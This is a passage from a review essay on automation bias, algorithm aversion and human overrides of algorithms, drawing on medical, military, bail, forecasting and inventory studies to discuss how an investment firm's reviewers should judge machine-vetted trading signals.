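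Studies with human readers also suggest that a model's explanations can persuade people without helping them judge its answers. In *Explaining Too Much?*, a preregistered experiment, 559 people solved ten reasoning problems with the help of a language model. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the model more than those who saw only its answers, but they did no better on the problems. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people could find it harder to spot a wrong answer when they saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two more studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong, and warns that this may encourage automation bias.

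The study of false trust also tested having the language model list points both for and against its answer. With these lists, people placed the least false trust in the model and remained good at detecting errors. An investment firm could ask any model that explains a signal to do the same. However, the list would leave out any objection the model did not generate, and the explanations in Lukassen and colleagues' study did not mention that some electricity figures were absurd for the season.

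Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, tried to make such explanations more accurate in finance. Their prediction model used 30 characteristics of American shares, such as momentum, volatility and trading volume. A language model then described how the importance of each had changed over six months. The share of its factual claims that matched the evidence was 70% when it worked out the trends from raw SHAP scores, and 99.6% when ordinary software calculated the trends and comparisons first.

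The researchers also gave the language model examples of past periods in which the importance of the inputs had changed in similar ways. The examples did not make the claims in its explanations more faithful, but people rated the explanations as more useful. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, a reviewer would know only that the prediction model relied on, say, volatility, and would still have to decide whether that reliance was a mistake.

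### Why suspected shortcuts are easier to find

Some audits have found what a model relies on even when the model was too complicated to read directly. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large, unfiltered set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death, so the model could go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other tools to examine models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that those models also relied on shortcuts.

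The asthma rule and the priest's visit were easy to catch because the inputs had names and the patterns were strange to anyone who read them. A blurred background is harder to catch because the inputs are pixels, and none of them is labelled as background. Published successes also leave out the audits that found nothing in a faulty model, so they can't be used to estimate how often audits catch faults. The pneumonia project is unusual because a later model revealed some of what the first audit had missed.

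In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare explanation methods to medical tests. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither can establish whether a patient is healthy. They argue that a reviewer should likewise begin with a specific fault to look for. For example, a model might report a tennis racket whenever it detects a person, because the two often appear together in its training images.

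A reviewer with a suspicion that specific may not need an explanation. The reviewer could collect photographs of people without rackets and count how often the model predicts one. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score works similarly, by adding the suspected signal and counting how many predictions change. Such a test gives a clearer answer than a heat map. Explanations could still help a reviewer form the suspicion in the first place, but they have performed worst at this task.

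Explanations may never show evidence of a shortcut. A heat map cannot highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has no tag, and TCAV covers only the concepts someone chose to test. Searching many inputs also produces false alarms. Suppose an explanation looks suspicious for 80% of real shortcuts and 20% of harmless inputs, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a reviewer already thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a particular shortcut, a suspicious explanation raises that to 80%. If the reviewer instead searches 50 inputs that each have a 1% chance of being a shortcut, about ten will look suspicious, each with only a 4% chance of being a shortcut.

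The reviewer also has to see that the pattern is wrong, which may be harder in finance than in medicine. None of the characteristics in Kim and colleagues' stock model would look out of place in a finance journal. Suppose a model was trained on prices that weren't adjusted for stock splits, so expensive shares seem prone to sudden collapse. SHAP would correctly show that the model relies on share price. A reviewer who didn't think of splits might decide that expensive shares are overvalued and approve the model. One who did could adjust the prices, retrain the model and check whether it still relied on share price.

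## Experiments on when people follow or reject a machine's advice

A reviewer who would judge a signal well alone may judge it differently after seeing a machine's advice. Reviewers sometimes follow bad advice or reject good advice. Experiments with doctors, military cadets and online workers have measured how often these errors happen, and a few have tested ways to prevent them.

### Too much trust and too little

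Research on automation bias began in aviation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites early work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who saw automation becoming a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but imperfect. The people without the aid did better. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events the aid did not report, and errors of commission, following its instructions even when instruments that were always right contradicted them.

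A reviewer at an investment firm makes an error of omission if they overlook a fault in the code because the automated checks did not flag it. If they approve a signal on the software's recommendation despite visible signs of the fault, they make an error of commission. Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can show people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Errors of omission could matter at least as much at a firm like Man Numeric, where software vets the signals first.

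Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found some aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

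One person can easily make both kinds of error. A reviewer who follows the machine in half of all disagreements, with no idea when it is right, will accept half of its mistakes and reject half of its corrections. If the reviewer trusted the machine more, they would reject fewer corrections but accept more mistakes. They can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling when the machine is right.

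Doctors sometimes rejected correct advice and sometimes followed wrong advice in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw one from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). In these cases, a switch was therefore only about 1.8 times as likely when CORA was right as when it was wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1.8).

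The doctors also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer, and this made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Switched when CORA was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because in the disagreements counted here, CORA was right 84% of the time when a doctor saw support in them and 67% when the doctor saw none. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors had little to warn them. A plausible economic explanation beside a spurious signal could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The counts are small, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

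### Doctors shown wrong answers

Other researchers have planted errors deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

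| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half of its accuracy.

Doctors can follow a model's wrong advice even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

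Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received the faulty ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. Every doctor had taken the course, so the loss might have been larger without it.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students misleading explanations, correct explanations or none. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

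Following a machine's advice does less damage when the machine is usually right. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Their overall performance improved, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it pushed the resulting estimates further from the truth.

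Researchers often measure the pull of numerical advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If an expert first estimates 40%, the machine estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, but general practitioners in a study of cancer risk gave an algorithm 0.54. The machine's estimate influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence grew when time was short, but remained slightly smaller than that of their own estimates.

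A weight of 0.5 on the advice is ideal when the person and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Moving towards the advice is therefore reasonable in itself, but it becomes a mistake when people move just as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an identical experiment in nine countries in 2022. These figures cover the easier rounds with AI advice:

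| Response | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a correct one | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms. The evidence on automation bias is fairly good. When the advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. But the public averaged 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

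The figures on aversion are much less informative. About half of the recommendations were correct, so the 44% of rounds counted as aversion make up nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so the count probably includes many rounds in which their first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

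### A lower threshold with the same accuracy

Advice can change a reviewer's judgement without changing how often the reviewer is right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without help. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from a system that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

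The researchers separated discrimination from threshold using two formulas:

discrimination = Z⁻¹(hit rate) − Z⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z⁻¹(hit rate) + Z⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

Neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. But a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Participants who saw no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those who worked without help.

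The reviewer in the earlier example accepted 70% of genuine signals and 40% of spurious ones. If that reviewer's threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same, they would accept 81% of genuine signals and 53% of spurious ones. From the list of 40 genuine and 47.5 spurious signals, they would keep about 32 genuine and 25 spurious, instead of 28 and 19. Overall accuracy would fall only from 65% to 62%, but the firm would trade six more spurious signals.

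Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. These "experts" were members of the public, though, so the experiment does not show how professionals would respond. A lower threshold can also be an improvement if people were too strict to begin with, for example at a firm that was rejecting too many good signals.

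The effort required to reject advice can also affect how readily people reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

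The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites this study as evidence of automation bias, because people corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort. But the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems mainly to have made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

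People who disliked AI were more accurate in this task because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The type of error mattered much more than attitudes to AI. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

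This is discouraging for reviewers of trading signals, because the hardest errors they face are also conceptual. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is difficult to check. A reviewer can compare a figure with a table in a minute, but may need days to rebuild a backtest.

### Whether the person improves on the machine

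If people accept bad advice and reject good advice, a firm might do better to let the machine decide alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had compared people, machines and the two together. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues selected came out between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results:

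| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the machine was better | −0.54 |

Working with a machine clearly helped people. But adding a person to a machine that was already better usually made the result worse.

Suppose, for example, that a machine answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Only the machine is right on 25.5% of the questions, and only the person is right on 10.5%. If the person switches answers as often as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did, the combination is right about 83% of the time. That is much better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, because the person is right only 43% of the time when they overrule the machine.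 If the person and the machine were each right 80% of the time, switching at the same rates would make the combination right about 85% of the time.

The example doesn't explain why combinations did so well when the person was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at recognising bad advice about it.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis from October, found a similar pattern. People and machines together did better than people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but worse than the better of person and machine by 0.35 across 171 results (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval includes the earlier loss of 0.23, so the loss has not clearly grown with newer models, but it persists. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so neither average is a reliable guide to a particular task.

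In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 doctors diagnose written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those with it had access to better answers than their own but hardly benefited.

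People can contribute to a decision without having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations with more than 2,100 written cases that combined diagnoses from medical professionals with those from five AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate. An investment firm could similarly ask reviewers for a private probability estimate and combine it with the statistical evidence by a fixed rule, instead of giving reviewers a veto.

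The meta-analysis also gives firms a reason to divide the work so that reviewers overrule the software only on tasks they do better, which may include spotting faults in the data.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The researchers expected this from laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

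Less deference does not guarantee better decisions. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first but still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone.

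Deciding before seeing the machine's advice also removes much of the time saving, and people may defend an answer because they have already given it. For an investment firm, the best reason to do it may be that it creates a record of the reviewer's judgement before and after the advice, which the firm could later use to count how often the advice had corrected a mistake and how often it had caused one.

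Another option is to show evidence without a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, this kept the threshold steady, and discrimination improved most in that group between the training and test phases. But these participants were slower, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

### Showing uncertainty and holding people responsible

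Warnings work better if they indicate which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation to be.

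The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the 14 points doctors lost to planted errors in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The traffic light gave doctors both new information and a reason to be careful, so some of the gain may have come from the other models catching the errors. The light would be less useful for mistakes that all the models share, such as a popular but false explanation for a trading signal.

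A general display of uncertainty may not help. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the threshold fell most in the group that saw an explanation with signs of uncertainty. The design does not show whether the explanation or the uncertainty was responsible.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Money alone had no effect in Beck and colleagues' study, which offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. However, the sum was small, and participants may have been unable to detect some of the errors. Accountability can also backfire if a firm blames reviewers only for signals that lose money, because reviewers can avoid blame by rejecting more signals, good and bad alike.

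### Training on errors and planting test cases

A machine's early errors do not always make people more careful. In Beck and colleagues' study, the first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. But nobody told the participants which figures had been wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

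*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* reanalyses the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected and suggests that feedback on outcomes, together with explanations from the AI, could help. The evidence is indirect because it compares different experiments instead of randomly assigning people to receive feedback. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Awareness alone will probably not be enough, since the trained doctors followed faulty recommendations.

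Bengio and colleagues mention a more practical idea, "reliance drills", which are periodic tests of whether an organisation's staff depend too much on AI. Such tests may become more necessary as machines improve, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 50 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

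An investment firm could run such drills with the test cases suggested earlier, attaching favourable recommendations to spurious signals and unfavourable ones to genuine signals. If it planted only spurious signals, reviewers could pass every test by distrusting the machine, and the firm would mistake stricter approval for a better ability to tell spurious signals from genuine ones. The drills would take reviewers' time, and a few cases would not be enough. If a reviewer approves 40% of the planted spurious signals, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 cases and about 10 with 100.

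The tests would have to continue for months, because people change as they get used to a machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with this. They divide the total effect of a machine's help into two parts:

total effect = effect on first use + effect of getting used to it

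If advice raises accuracy by five points on first use but growing complacency later lowers it by eight, the machine does harm overall, yet a one-afternoon trial would show a benefit. Wang and Baiocchi also want researchers to measure what happens when the machine is taken away. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians, three months after AI support was introduced, had become worse at detecting tumours without it. A firm could check for the same problem by occasionally asking its reviewers to judge planted signals without a recommendation.

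## Field records of people overriding algorithms

Experienced people in courts, shops and government offices override algorithms every day, in decisions with real consequences. Records of these overrides could show whether people improve on the algorithm, but they usually contain only the result of the override, not what would have happened if the person had followed the algorithm.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

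A judge who jails a defendant before trial cannot learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using records from bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested again before trial.

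A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. To separate discrimination from threshold, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases the same share of defendants

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 80, the ones with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those, and 12 of them committed misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 15% if none of the ten had committed misconduct and 27.5% if all of them had. The judge's 20% lies between the two, so the judge could have done better or worse than the algorithm.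 In the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0%, assuming every jailed defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, assuming none would have.

Other judges' decisions can fill the gap, because the court's rota assigns cases to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In the invented example, suppose misconduct among released low-scoring defendants is 17% for judges who release 90% of them and 17.5% for judges who release 95%. Extending this trend to judges who release all of them gives 18%. That would be the algorithm's misconduct rate, two percentage points lower than that of the judge with 20%. The method depends on the trend continuing, but the trend needs to be extended only slightly when many judges are lenient.

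Companies can avoid the extrapolation by running an experiment that randomizes which overrides take effect. Researchers have also learned from accidents, such as a software fault that showed staff the wrong scores.

An investment firm can check its rejections of an algorithm's output more easily than a court can, because the shares in a rejected strategy go on trading. The firm can calculate what the signal would have earned, though a clear answer may take years.

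### Judges who beat the algorithm

The bail data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these, and jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

These overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones.

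The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the information the algorithm used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

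To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by consistently applying their usual rules to the algorithm's inputs and ignoring everything else they knew.

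The 10% is an estimate for the whole group after allowing for luck. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were best, even though the average judge had handled about 600 cases. A firm that wanted to let only its best reviewers override the software would find them much harder to identify if each considered a few dozen signals a year.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern among hiring managers at 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations made worse hires, on average, than managers with similar applicants who overrode them less often. This suggests that the typical override was a mistake, but a few managers may still have had good judgement, as a few of the judges did.

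Pressure can also change how often people override an algorithm without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a recommendation partly protects a judge from blame if the decision turns out badly. An investment committee's overrides may also partly reflect who would take the blame for a loss.

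### Planners who adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasts largely avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. A company learns its sales whichever forecast it used, so researchers can score both the computer's forecast and the planner's revision against the same figure. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) did this for four companies. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), lists 66,068 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a household products maker and a retailer. Planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the computer's forecasts. The retailer's planners, who had far more forecasts to review, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

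*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that changes by the manufacturers' planners reduced the forecasts' average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners needed a good reason to risk a large change, but made small ones partly to show they were doing their job. If so, a company would gain nothing by telling planners to make bigger changes.

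Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning sales turned out lower than the computer had forecast. Upward changes were also larger, averaging 57.5% of the original forecast, compared with 21.7% for downward changes. If the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, the planners would have reduced the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Analysts who want to see their signals traded may put similar pressure on a reviewer.

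Planners also found reasons for sales movements that were probably random. A planner might say that sales had risen because customers were stocking up before a price increase. If sales had not risen before the previous year's increase, the planner might blame high interest rates. These explanations made planners overconfident that they could improve on the computer's forecasts.

The retailer's results show how easily researchers can misjudge an override. Upward changes there more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand, not the most likely sales, so their figures were intentionally high. Fildes and Goodwin still criticised them for calling these figures forecasts and for never working out how much extra stock was worth holding. Similarly, a reviewer may reject a genuine signal because it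 would be expensive to trade or because the firm already holds a similar one. Such a rejection doesn't show that the reviewer failed to recognise the signal as genuine.

### Merchants who knew about new products

The strongest evidence from business comes from experiments at sellers of replacement car parts. In Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, an algorithm recommended slow-selling products for stores to stop stocking. The company's merchants, who chose what the stores sold, rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the researchers randomly chose some stores to ignore the merchants' overrides, while others followed them. The trial covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months.

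The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. Most of the products were older, and the algorithm did better on those, but the overrides raised profit on new products by more than 23%. New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to use, but merchants can ask manufacturers how the parts are selling, and they told the researchers that they often did. Manufacturers see the demand before independent shops do because car owners usually get parts from a dealer while the car is under warranty.

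In a later experiment, merchants adjusted the sales forecast fed into an inventory algorithm, which still decided what to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. Letting people contribute what they know may work better than giving them a veto, but comparing the two experiments doesn't prove this because they also involved different decisions.

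The benefits were again uneven. In the web appendix to their study, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divide the 17,476 products into ten groups by how much profit they had earned before. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the overall gain, and in three of the less profitable groups the merchants' changes reduced profit. The merchants may have taken more care over products that mattered more. Their changes also reduced the average squared error of the forecasts for the 521 new products from 6.0 to 2.4, while the error for established products stayed at about 2.25.

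The appendix explains when changing a forecast makes it more accurate. Apart from any constant bias,

variance of the new error = variance of the algorithm's error + variance of the change + 2 × covariance of the algorithm's error and the change

Changes unrelated to the algorithm's error always make the forecast noisier, because they add their own variance to that of the error. To help, changes must tend to go in the opposite direction to the error, with a covariance below minus half their own variance. The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's error, so they reduced the variance of the error by about 1,770 (2,361 − 2 × 2,065 ≈ −1,770). If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something useful, but their changes would have made the forecasts worse.

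The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who adjusts a signal's estimated return. Some knowledge of the economics is not enough if the adjustments are too large or too inconsistent. A firm could keep more of the benefit by applying only part of each one. If the merchants' covariance had been −1,000, their full changes would have increased the variance by 361, while using 40% of each change would have reduced it by about 420 (0.16 × 2,361 − 0.8 × 1,000).

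### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

None of these algorithms was broken. The closest field test of whether people can detect bad outputs comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

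The county later discovered that a fault had made some scores wrong, mainly because live database searches were returning zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% in the second. Among cases whose correct score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, workers investigated about the same share even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

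Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the supervisor requirement and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they were only slightly more sceptical of the mistaken ones. A fuller analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found signs that the mistaken requirement had led workers to investigate cases that did not need investigation. But only 41 cases displayed the requirement by mistake, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points.

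The fault also did not affect cases at random. Cases with scores that were too low turned out to be riskier than cases with the same correct score, so workers may have heard something alarming on the phone and would then have investigated regardless of what the tool displayed. They clearly paid some attention to the tool, because after its introduction they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the others.

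De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had the call and the original records, which still contained the correct information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so staff who started later might do worse. The tool displayed only a score. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault or persuaded them not to check the records.

The workers apparently corrected many individual decisions without realising that the tool was faulty. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a few odd signals may protect the firm from them while the fault that produced them remains in the code. To find the fault, someone would have to look at the overrides together and notice, for example, that most involved the same data source.

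The result also doesn't hold in every organisation. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that helped American immigration officers decide whom to detain. The paper reports that after the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain. It also reports that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, so the second human review made overrides less effective. Officers may have taken the change as an instruction, though, since it was not a hidden fault.

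People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. Fogliato and colleagues cite Bushway and others' study of sentencing in Maryland, where court staff had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too short, but tended to discount recommendations that were too long.

### Fund managers and stock picks

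Comparisons in finance are less informative. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic hedge funds, which trade by fixed rules, with discretionary funds, whose managers decide each trade. It found that the two groups performed similarly between 1996 and 2014, after adjusting for volatility and exposure to well-known risk factors. Some of its authors worked for Man Group, which runs systematic funds.

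The result suggests that neither approach is clearly superior, but it is weak evidence about human review. People at a systematic fund choose the data, approve the signals and may switch off a model that is losing money, and discretionary managers often consult models. The two kinds of fund also attract different people and trade different assets, and no manager was randomly assigned to either. A fund's return also depends on trading costs and luck, so it can't show whether rejecting a particular signal was a good decision.

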